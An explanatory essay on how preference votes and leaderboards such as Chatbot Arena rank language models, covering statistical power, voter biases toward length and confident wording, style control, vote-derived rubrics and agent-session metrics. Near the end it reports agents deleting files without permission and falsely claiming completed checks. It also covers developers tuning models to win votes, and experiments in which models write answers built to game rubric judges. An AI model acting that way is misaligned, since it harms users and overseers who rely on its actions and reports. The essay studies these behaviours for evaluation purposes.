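Here δ is the distance between a model's true win rate and 50%, and n is the number of votes, excluding ties, that gives a standard test at the 5% significance level a 90% chance of detecting that difference. If a model wins 55% of the time, δ is 0.05 and n is about 1,051. Halving δ quadruples n.

Large differences can be detected with few votes. Lee examined 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena with at least 200 votes each. The median margin was 32 percentage points, for which 26 votes would be enough. But six of the pairs were within 10 points of an even split, and a typical one of those needed about 506 votes. Failing to find a difference with fewer votes would not show that the models were equally good.

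The leading models are much closer than that. By Lee's rule, using direct votes alone, it would take about 26,000 votes to confirm the 7-point lead at the top of the November ranking and about 1.3 million to confirm the one-point lead in the software category. A leaderboard also uses each model's contests with others, so these figures don't apply to it exactly, but they show that a one-point lead means little.

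Each model's Arena score has a confidence interval, a range likely to include the true value. Since November 2025, Arena has published a range of possible ranks for each model to show this uncertainty. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the lower end of its own.

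A small example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the software behind the rankings, shows how wide this range can be. Grok 4 came third with 1,093 points and an interval from 1,078 to 1,108. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly above it, so Grok 4 could have been as high as second. Seven models had intervals that reached above 1,078, so Grok 4 could also have been eighth or lower.

Companies can also test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena before choosing which one to release. If they pick the version with the highest score, part of that score is probably luck, so Arena marks the score as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes. New votes correct for the luck, but the company may still have picked the version that best suits Arena's visitors.

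More consistent prompts can reduce the number of votes needed. Lee compared Chatbot Arena with MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks and explicit scoring guidance. For the same pairs of models, results typically varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. In exchange for this consistency, MT-Bench covers fewer kinds of use, which doesn't matter to a buyer who has only one use.

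### Careless votes and honest disagreement

These calculations assume that people vote for the answer they prefer, but some visitors may click only to see the models' names. Zhao, Rush and Goyal simulated this in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2025) by replacing 10% of about 55,000 public votes on 64 models with random ones. Of the three models they checked, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st.

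Random votes favor no model in the long run, so they mainly shrink the gaps between models. If 10% of the votes in the support example were random, Model B's lead over Model A would fall from 104 points to about 93. Moves of five places in both directions suggest that the models were close together and had few votes each. The current leaderboard has roughly 25 times as many votes per model as that dataset, so its rankings should be steadier, though many of its leading models are only a point or two apart.

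Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many real votes are careless. Chiang and colleagues found that votes on the site agreed well with experts' judgments, so careless votes can't be the majority. In September 2025, Arena began filtering out users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Dishonest votes are a separate risk, since Zhao and colleagues showed that people could raise a model's rank by deliberately voting for it.

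Filtering by disagreement doesn't work well, because careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students unlimited time to judge answers to broad questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students considered five qualities separately, including reasoning, organization and writing style. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people can disagree even when they are asked about specific qualities.

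Zhao and colleagues argue that such disagreement is useful information and that a ranking should reflect it. If people split evenly over two models' answers to an open question, neither model should rank far above the other. That is reasonable for a ranking of general appeal, but a buyer who knows what the answers are for has no reason to give equal weight to the votes of people who wanted something else.

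The support team could hold its own vote instead. If its staff voted on pairs of notes from Models A and B and actually applied the team's weights, Model A would win about 86% of the time, and by Lee's rule about 21 votes would be enough to detect the difference. The team would then know which model to choose, but a result of 18 votes to 3 wouldn't show whether Model A won because it got the dates right or because its notes were short.

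## What people reward when they choose the better answer

To find out why people choose one output over another, researchers collect separate judgments of each quality for many outputs and check which qualities go with high scores or wins.

### Errors that lower an overall score

Hosking and colleagues, who objected that one overall score hides annotators' trade-offs, also measured those trade-offs. They picked ten kinds of error that would count against an output in almost any task. An output could be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive or off topic. It could refuse a reasonable request, ignore a required format or length, or go beyond what a chatbot can do, such as by offering to make a phone call. It could also state false facts, contradict itself or be what the support team would call unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents material in the prompt.

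The 900 outputs came from four language models and from human writers. They summarized news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. One group of online workers marked the errors in each output. A different group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. This second group saw two outputs side by side but scored each one instead of voting for the better one.

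Keeping the groups separate mattered because looking for errors changes the overall score a person gives. Hosking and colleagues also asked the first group, who had looked for errors, for overall scores, and those scores followed the errors more closely than the second group's did.

A regression then estimated how much each error lowered the second group's scores. Refusing to answer lowered them the most, while false facts and unfaithfulness lowered them much less. The regression gave no weight to four of the ten errors, but these were also the rarest, so the data could hardly have shown an effect.

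People may give false facts little weight because they don't mind them or because they don't notice them. Workers agreed less about false facts (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), because refusals are easy to spot, while finding a false fact often means looking something up.

### First impressions and confident wording

To check that workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some pairs in which one output answered a different prompt. For example, a question about how to make sloe gin might get good instructions for changing a tire. That answer would be useless, but everything in it would still be true, and workers were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

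Workers correctly scored the mismatched output lower overall more than 97% of the time. But they also marked more false facts and self-contradictions in mismatched outputs, although a mismatch has no bearing on either. Their judgments of repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse in the same way.

This is a halo effect, the influence of an overall impression on ratings of separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists it among the best-documented effects in human essay grading. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that it affected SummEval's crowd workers too. Hosking and colleagues think precise instructions, examples and training would reduce it but not remove it. If the support team asks its staff for separate scores, it should still check some of the faithfulness scores against the threads.

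Confident wording can make errors harder to notice. In a second experiment with 1,500 new outputs, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Workers marked errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table leaves out refusals, which became much more common under the cautious instruction.

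| Hidden instruction | False facts: workers | False facts: researchers | Unfaithful: workers | Unfaithful: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The workers found the fewest false facts in the authoritative outputs, which actually had the most by the researchers' count. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so there was less in them that could be wrong.

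The sample covered five versions of the instructions, so each of the researchers' figures comes from at most about 60 outputs. The rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is unlikely to be. The researchers rated the outputs themselves, knowing what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

These results suggest that false facts received little weight at least partly because people did not notice them. The regression relied on errors that workers had marked, and workers missed most of the errors that the researchers found.

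Assertive outputs also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), as did outputs with complex language (0.53). The correlation with assertiveness can't show whether assertiveness raised the scores or whether better answers sounded more assertive.

These results are from 2023 and involve models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, which are far weaker than current ones, so the error rates in the table are out of date. How people read answers has probably changed less, but they have had three more years of practice with chatbots, so newer evidence is needed.

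### Accuracy, length and tone in newer votes

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed 128,317 English-language votes cast on Arena in the summer of 2024 and between April and July 2025. An LLM judge scored the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers estimated how accuracy, length, formatting and tone each affected the choice when the others were equal.

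Accuracy had the largest effect, mainly because voters rejected bad answers. For a voter with average tastes, an answer scoring 7 for accuracy beat one scoring 3 in 73% of cases, but a perfect answer beat one scoring 7 in only 57%. An answer longer by one standard deviation, a measure of how much lengths typically vary, won 60% of the time.

These figures allow a rough prediction for the two support notes. One standard deviation in length on Arena is roughly a threefold difference, and Output B, at 160 words, is about 3.6 times as long as Output A. Under the judge's instructions, an answer with a minor error could score a 6 or 7. If Output A scored 10 and Output B scored 7 because of its wrong date, the average voter would choose Output B about 52% of the time, because its greater length would slightly outweigh the error.

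That prediction uses average tastes across all kinds of prompts, and people who actually wanted a handover note might vote differently. The LLM judge also makes mistakes. When a second judge rescored a sample, the two put an answer in the same band (low, middle or high) 81% of the time. Random scoring errors would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is.

Users' tastes vary a lot around the average. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight and that 9% prefer shorter answers. An answer with a table beats an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, yet 42% of users would rather not have the table. But the analysis treats every vote separately, so it can't distinguish people who always like brevity from people who wanted a short answer that day. The same person might want a long recipe at home and short notes at work.

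Confident wording brought no advantage in these votes. Against an otherwise identical answer that a classifier labeled neither assertive nor tentative, an assertive answer won about 49% of the time and a tentative one about 48%. Voters could still be overlooking mistakes in confident answers. The formula used in the analysis applies the same penalty for a mistake whatever the answer's tone, so it couldn't detect this.

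People may also reward answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined this in Chatbot Arena votes and two other preference datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so people who prefer a validating answer aren't necessarily rewarding flattery.

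Knowing which model wrote an answer can also affect how people rate it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Arena avoids some of this by keeping models anonymous during voting, and a company can also hide the models' names when its staff compare them.

### When a longer answer is a better one

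The data-labeling company Scale AI runs a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare their current model's answer with another model's. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers that were 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while those that were 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

These are raw win rates, so part of the difference may come from better models writing longer answers. When Scale AI estimated the ranking with length held equal, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Holding formatting equal raised OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

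Users even preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they saw the wait as a sign of more thorough thinking, though an unmeasured factor could also explain the pattern. These users were mostly young and highly educated, and their prompts were mainly everyday questions, chat and writing requests.

Preferring the longer answer is sensible when the shorter one lacks something its reader needs. Suppose a 20-word note leaves out that the customer wants a refund, and a 45-word note includes it. The team would choose the 45-word note. They would also choose it over a 160-word note that adds the history of the complaint.

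*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,293 French votes from compar:IA, and its results fit this account. Among shorter answers, a length advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 59%. Among longer answers, the same advantage was associated with only 6.3% higher odds, which would raise an even chance to about 51.5%. Extra words are more likely to help a short answer because it is more likely to be missing something.

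Hosking and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that overall scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. But neither result gives a length that suits every task. The median answer in the French data had 691 tokens, so both support notes would count as short there, and voters might well favor the longer one. Whether a note is missing something depends on its reader, and the support staff can open the thread for details the note leaves out.

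In the French votes, bold text was one of the features most consistently associated with winning. Even among 2,943 votes on summaries, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 34.7% higher odds of winning. Bold text may help someone find the customer's request in a long note, but in a ticketing system that shows only plain text, the same note would be full of stray asterisks.

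The summary figure is only suggestive, because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts with unvalidated keyword rules. They also point out that their results are associations. Better models may use more formatting as part of better answers, or formatting may win votes by itself. To find out which, a site would have to vary formatting at random while keeping the content the same.

The link between bold text and winning was much weaker in conversations with several turns. In the analysis of formatting alone, the increase in the odds of winning fell from 30.1% to 7.4%. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what each model can do, but people who continue a conversation may also want different things from those who stop after one answer.

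Professional readers could have different tastes. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked practicing attorneys to compare legal work, and they have more reason than a casual visitor to care how long a document takes to read.

### Choosing and training models to win votes

Developers benefit from ranking high on public leaderboards, so they have a reason to build whatever voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this had happened on Chatbot Arena, using combined records of about two million contests. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on the site.

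Singh and colleagues object that picking the best score from many versions of a model rewards luck, even when the versions are equally good. When they submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues simulated the selection and reported that testing ten versions could raise the best score by about 100 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this figure depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated versions varied. LMArena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to fade to zero as new votes come in. It also notes that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

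The reply is convincing about luck, since a version with an 11-point lead wins fewer than 52% of votes. But a version that pleases visitors because it writes longer answers will keep its advantage however many votes are cast. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models, and that testing does this. The version that wins the most votes may still not be the best one for a buyer who needs short notes.

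Developers can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, where an LLM judge compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The researchers highlighted the relative gain of 112% between the first and last figures.

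LMArena replies that a fixed test scored by an LLM judge instead of human votes doesn't represent its leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation was measured on existing models and may not hold for models trained on Arena data. According to an LLM judge, training on Arena data helps a great deal with Arena-like prompts, but the experiment can't show how many human votes the training would have won.

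It also can't show what improved. The models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%, so they didn't improve at everything. They may have learned to give better answers to the questions that Arena's visitors ask, which would help some buyers, or they may have learned a style that the judge liked, which might not help any.

Hosking and colleagues have more direct, though weaker, evidence about style. Workers rated Llama 2's answers as more assertive than other models' answers of the same overall quality. Llama 2 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

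### When comparisons recover the right order

This doesn't mean that rankings from comparisons mostly reflect style. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested such rankings on questions with known answers from five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which contain hard academic questions; SimpleQA, which contains factual questions; GSM8K; and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers.

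Researchers ranked 10 to 27 models by accuracy on each benchmark. Five LLM judges then compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct answer. The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into a second ranking, which they compared with the first.

The rankings were similar. Remeli and Hardt measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order in both rankings and 0 if half the pairs are reversed. Tau averaged above 0.79 across the benchmarks for each of the three OpenAI judges. With the smallest judge, gpt-oss-20b, 6% to 9% of pairs were reversed on four of the benchmarks, but 20% were on SimpleQA.

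SimpleQA was a hard test because the judge, gpt-oss-20b, could answer only 4.9% of its questions correctly. When the researchers asked it to mark each answer right or wrong instead of comparing answers, 38.2% of pairs were reversed. Comparison can evidently work even when the judge lacks the knowledge to grade answers individually. A strong judge gains less from comparison. With OpenAI's o3, marking answers individually agreed slightly better with the accuracy ranking on average (0.85) than comparing them did (0.81).

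Holding length and formatting equal barely changed the rankings. This is surprising, because in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. A ranking based on these comparisons alone still had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy.

Part of the explanation is that some models repeated themselves after giving their final answer. Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one answer in each of 500 pairs. When both answers were right or both were wrong, the judge chose the altered answer 29% of the time, down from 65% without the repetition. When only one was right, the repetition made no clear difference. Answers with repetition were also more often wrong, so choosing answers without it tended to favor the more accurate model.

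Style can therefore sway many individual comparisons without distorting the models' ranking, as long as it either correlates with accuracy or favors no model consistently. A model that writes long answers to everything has the same advantage in every comparison, and more comparisons won't average it away.

The judges in this experiment were language models, so the result doesn't show that human voters are as good at finding the accurate model. The French votes offer some evidence about people. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the compar:IA ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 across 38 models. Human voters evidently reward much of what benchmarks measure. The two correlations use different formulas, so they can't be compared directly.

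Every question also had a right answer, and Remeli and Hardt leave open whether the result holds for open-ended tasks. They removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another model's, but the leaders on Arena are often nearly tied. They did not test models that developers had trained to win comparisons.

Their judges also answered a narrower question than Arena's voters. They chose the answer they were more confident was correct, so the comparison was pairwise but concerned only correctness. Someone who only has to choose the better support note may never check the date in the thread, but having to decide which note is correct gives them a reason to.

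## Recovering separate qualities from preference votes

Researchers still have the answers that past voters read, even though they can't ask those voters a narrower question. They can measure properties of the answers, such as length, and estimate how much each property helped an answer win.

### Holding length and formatting equal

In 2024, some people who followed Chatbot Arena wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang examined whether the models' writing style was part of the reason. Their style control method adds measured features such as length and formatting to the ranking regression, so that it estimates the models' strengths with those features held equal.

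In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two strengths is the log-odds of a win, meaning the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. Style control adds a term for each feature:

log-odds that A beats B = (bA − bB) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is a coefficient for how strongly that feature goes with winning. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the difference is relative:

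z₁ = (length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

The formula gives a larger value for the same gap when the answers are shorter. A gap of 20 tokens gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. For the support team's two notes, with 160 and 45 words, the figure is 0.56.

The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because note lengths vary from prompt to prompt. If Model B usually beats Model A when its note is much longer, but rarely when the two notes are about the same length, the regression attributes more of B's success to length and less to B's strength.

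With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had a much larger effect than any of the three kinds of formatting.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7, which wrote more soberly, rose. Length still had the largest coefficient, 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative tone. The number of emoji made almost no difference.

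Tone appears to matter more in the raw results, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Other features of cheerful answers probably account for some of that gap. When LMArena left length and formatting out of the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042. The estimated effect of a feature therefore depends on which other features are in the regression.

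### What the adjustment leaves out and what it removes

In the support example, the public gave no weight to conciseness and a weight of 2 to detail. If the length of a note rises exactly in step with its detail, the length term absorbs all the credit the public gave for detail. The totals then include only faithfulness and clarity, and come to 1.7 for Models A and C and 1.3 for Model B.

The adjustment moves Model A above Model B, as the team wants. But Models A and C tie, because the adjustment removes the advantage of long notes without favoring short ones. The team would prefer Model A's notes to Model C's about 77% of the time because they are more concise.

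The adjusted score estimates how Model B would do if its notes were as short as Model A's, but the team would have to read the longer notes that Model B actually writes.

Token counts measure length, which isn't the same as conciseness. The 20-word note that left out the refund was short but not concise, while a note on a complicated case may need 160 words and contain nothing superfluous.

More seriously, the adjustment can remove real quality. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Voters may be rewarding the reasoning, but the regression accounts only for the extra length and attributes some of the win to that. A model that explains its reasoning well is then rated lower than it should be. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, and they hoped to run randomized trials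 of length and formatting. They also concede that which features should count as distortions is partly a matter of interpretation.

The same coefficient for a feature also has to apply to every prompt and every voter. In the French votes from compar:IA, extra length helped short answers far more than long ones, which a single coefficient can't represent. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made the plain Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

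Arena still corrects for some things in this way, such as voters' preference for the answer on the left in converted chats. Style is harder to correct for because, unlike position, it can make an answer better. In July 2026, Arena wrote that rewarding style is "not an incorrect thing to do", because formatting and prose are part of communicating well. Its main worry was that an attractive style might hide errors.

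### Looking for qualities that nobody listed

Style control works only on features that somebody thought to measure. Other methods search the votes for the qualities that matter.

Some developers train models using a constitution, a list of written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025) works in the opposite direction and infers principles from choices. Given pairs of answers with the winner marked, a language model proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method then merges similar principles and checks which ones reproduce the recorded winners. The output is a short, readable list with entries like "choose the answer that is more concise".

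*VibeCheck* (2024) compares particular models using their answers to the same prompts and people's votes on those answers. A language model describes how the answers differ, for example in friendliness or formality, and LLM judges then score pairs of answers on each difference. Regressions estimate which differences distinguish the models and which are associated with winning the vote. The first result would be more useful to the support team, which could learn that Model B writes longer notes than Model A and decide for itself whether that is good.

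*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) relies less on a language model's guesses about what matters. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers. This neural network describes each difference using a few features from a larger set. A language model then puts the features into words, and a regression relates them to the votes. This separates the differences that a dataset contains from the ones its voters reward. If the two answers in every pair were about equally long, researchers could not tell from the votes whether voters preferred shorter answers.

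The support team still needs to check the qualities these methods find, because a language model might describe a feature as "clear" when it really measures the number of headings. The team could read some notes that score high on the feature and some that score low, which is much less work than reading all the votes.

### Rubrics derived from votes

A list of qualities can also serve as a rubric for scoring new answers. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) built rubrics from preference data and tested several of their properties. For each of 1,000 pairs of answers, a language model listed 5 to 15 criteria on which the answers differed and scored both answers from 0 to 10 on each criterion.

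The lists overlapped heavily, so the researchers grouped similar criteria and had a language model rewrite each group as one. They merged criteria only if no answer could score high on one and low on another. Accuracy about biology and accuracy about the database language SQL therefore stayed separate. In UltraFeedback, one of four datasets they used, 3,151 candidate criteria shrank to 711 and then to a final list of 20.

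A criterion such as "explains the code" doesn't apply to a prompt about a refund. On average, 58% of the 20 criteria, or between 11 and 12, applied to a given prompt. Criteria can also duplicate one another. If every answer that scores well for "organized" also scores well for "easy to follow", the two effectively measure the same quality. Roy and colleagues examined how the scores rose and fell together and found that the 20 criteria covered about 15 independent dimensions.

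They then gave the rubric to LLM judges and asked them to pick the winners of 3,000 other pairs from each dataset. The judges agreed with the recorded preference 65.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The result was modest partly because the method had favored criteria on which answers often differed, whether or not the higher-scoring answer won. Roy and colleagues give length and brevity as examples. These criteria can distinguish many pairs, but the answer that scores higher on them wins only about half the time. Their second version of the rubric kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. Accuracy rose to 68.6%, but only 34% of the criteria now applied to a typical prompt, and the number of independent dimensions fell to 11.

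This selection may discard a criterion that matters to a buyer with a specific need. Shorter responses can win half the time because no voter cares about length, or because half the voters want brevity and half don't. In the second case, brevity is one of the most useful criteria to know about, because a team that wants short notes agrees with only half the voters. The rubric that better predicts the average voter could then be worse for that team.

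*PReMISE* includes the same tests for rubrics from other methods. Auto-Rubric also derives its criteria from preference pairs, while AgentEval writes them from a task description without votes. The numbers of criteria and dimensions, as well as the share that applies, are for UltraFeedback, while the accuracy is an average over all four datasets.

| Rubric | Criteria | Share that applies to a prompt | Independent dimensions | Agreement with held-out preferences |
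|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 4 | 63% | 4 | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3% | 10 | 68.7% |
| AgentEval | 4 | 82% | 3 | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, first version | 20 | 58% | 15 | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, second version | 20 | 34% | 11 | 68.6% |

These rubrics are very different, yet four of the five are within about one point of one another in accuracy. Auto-Rubric is the most accurate, although on average fewer than one of its 20 criteria applies to a prompt. AgentEval does almost as well without learning from any votes. The accuracies are probably similar because the judges already have a fair idea of which answer people will prefer, and the rubric changes their choices only a little. With the smallest of the three judges, the second PReMISE rubric did worse than no rubric.

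High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a rubric lists the reasons behind people's votes. The evidence is even weaker for UltraFeedback, whose preferences came from an AI model. The figures for applicability and independent dimensions better indicate what a rubric can distinguish, but neither shows that the rubric's criteria matter to a particular user.

A rubric can also predict ordinary choices well and still be easy to exploit. Roy and colleagues describe a customer-support answer that promises a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30. A judge told to look for something "helpful, factual, and clear" might give the answer a high score because it reads well. To measure this risk, they had one language model write answers designed to score high on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A judge scored the answers, and a third model checked whether the high-scoring answers were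 exploits.

With the first PReMISE rubric, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. After the researchers revised the wording, for instance by stating when a criterion applies or what it must not reward, the success rate fell to 36.0% and agreement between judges hardly changed. These rates are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model flagged.

### Checking facts beside the votes

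A site can also measure a quality directly instead of inferring it from votes. Arena did this for factual accuracy in July 2026, reasoning that voters seldom have time to check claims. It takes a random sample of contests, splits each answer into single claims, and keeps the objective ones that can be checked on the web. AI agents with search tools then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factual accuracy, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

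Arena then looks for the strengths that best fit both kinds of result. In simplified form, it minimizes

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factual results

where w is the weight on facts, 25% by default. At 0% the ranking depends only on votes, and at 100% only on facts. For the launch, Arena checked about 1.3 million claims from some 130,000 text contests and found that 87% were true.

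The two scores were only weakly correlated across models, so the fact-checking adds information that the votes lack. As the weight on facts increased, OpenAI and Grok models held steady or gained, while Claude and Gemini models held steady or lost. A buyer who cares mostly about accuracy could therefore reasonably choose a different model. The plain vote ranking remains the default, and according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, users have to select the factual version under "Corrections".

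An answer that makes no checkable claims ties on factual accuracy if the other answer's claims are true on the whole, and wins if they are false. A model still can't reach the top by refusing to say anything, because people would vote against it.

Averaging over claims can reward unnecessary length. If an answer makes three true claims and one false one, and the agents judge each with certainty, its average is 75%. Adding six true but unnecessary background facts raises the average to 90%, although the false claim is still there.

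The support team also couldn't use this method to catch Output B's wrong date, because the date contradicts a private complaint thread and no website shows when the customer wrote in. The method would either skip the claim or have nothing to check it against. The team needs to know whether an output is faithful to its source, which is a different quality from being true according to the web.

### Recording what happens in real work

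Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, doesn't ask anyone to compare answers. A user gives a job to one AI agent, and the site chooses at random which model runs it. Arena then measures what happens in the session. The first version had five signals:

- Confirmed success came from the user's last click on an approve or disapprove button.
- Praise versus complaint compared the numbers of approving and complaining messages.
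- Steerability was the share of corrections after which the user accepted the fix.
- Bash recovery counted how many attempts the agent needed to get a command line working again after its own mistake.
- Tool hallucination recorded calls to tools that don't exist.

If users chose their own models, they might give their hardest jobs to the ones they consider best. Random assignment prevents this, so over many sessions each model gets a similar mix of hard and easy jobs. A model's effect on a signal is then its average result minus the average for all models, with each model counted equally. If users approved 70% of one model's jobs and the average for all models was 62%, that model's effect on approval would be 8 percentage points.

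This experiment provides stronger evidence about cause than style control can, but only about the effect of the model as a whole. If users approve more of Model A's work, the experiment shows that Model A caused the higher approval, but not whether users liked its brevity or its accuracy. To find out, Arena would also have to vary brevity and accuracy at random.

Two of the signals did not measure what they were meant to. Steerability was originally scored only on what happened after a correction, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to do well, while one that was right the first time got no credit. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge. The bash signal had the same flaw because it left out sessions without errors, and in October Arena replaced it with the rate of failures per command. Both signals had reasonable names, and the flaw became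 clear only from checking which sessions counted.

In November, Arena reorganized the ranking as the Agent Arena Index. Arena says the index gives equal weight to four signals: task completion (formerly confirmed success), praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. The index no longer includes tool hallucination.

An average of four signals can hide differences just as an average of benchmarks can, but users can also see each signal separately. On November 22, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 1,487 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked third with 1,329. On task completion alone, Sonnet scored slightly higher than Fable, with 1,346 points to 1,338, so someone who cares only about finished jobs might well choose Sonnet. Its median cost per task was also lower, at $8.38 against $33.11 for Fable.

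These signals are closer to the support team's daily work than a vote between two anonymous answers, but they still mix qualities. A user who approves a job may have liked its accuracy, its length or simply that it was done. Steerability may show how well a model responds to "make it shorter", which is useful when someone is there to ask for changes. It is less relevant when a model writes hundreds of notes unattended, because the first version has to be right, and Bash reliability is irrelevant to the notes.

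Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on October 8, focuses on failures that users may not notice. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions and found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they never made. The index has three separately defined signals. Unauthorized action means going beyond the user's request or permissions, deceptive completion means claiming that an unfinished task is done, and false attribution means ascribing something to the user that the evidence contradicts.

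These definitions are narrow enough for a buyer to identify what went wrong, which isn't possible from a lost vote alone. All three matter to a team that lets an agent close cases by itself. But they apply only to the agent's dealings with its own user. If the agent writes in a note that a customer asked for a replacement when the thread shows they asked for a refund, the mistake resembles false attribution but falls outside the definition, because the customer isn't the agent's user.

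## Writing criteria for a particular task

The support team can write its own criteria instead of inferring what it wants from other people's votes or clicks. But "good notes" is too vague to check, and turning it into a usable list of criteria takes several rounds of work.

### Checking outputs by hand

For *EvalLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who designed prompts for new applications, including writing aids and teaching tools. All eight judged outputs by reading them, because no automatic metric covered the qualities their task needed. Seven said some of these qualities were subjective.

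Reading outputs takes time, so the designers tested each prompt change on only one to three inputs. That is too few to reliably catch an occasional fault. If one support note in ten has a wrong date, someone who checks three notes will miss the problem about 73% of the time. Four of the designers also saved effort by checking only their most important criteria. One of them had found that changing the prompt to meet one criterion made its outputs fail others they had met before.

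Most designers started with some criteria in mind, but five of the eight added more as they read the outputs, often because they found flaws they hadn't expected. Several also struggled to decide what would meet a subjective criterion.

### Getting help from a judge

Kim and colleagues built a program, also called EvalLM, that uses an LLM judge to do much of the reading. The user writes two versions of a prompt, and a model runs both on the same inputs. The user also names each criterion and describes it in a sentence or two. The judge makes a separate pairwise comparison for each criterion, in which it scores both outputs out of 10, explains the difference and highlights the relevant passages.

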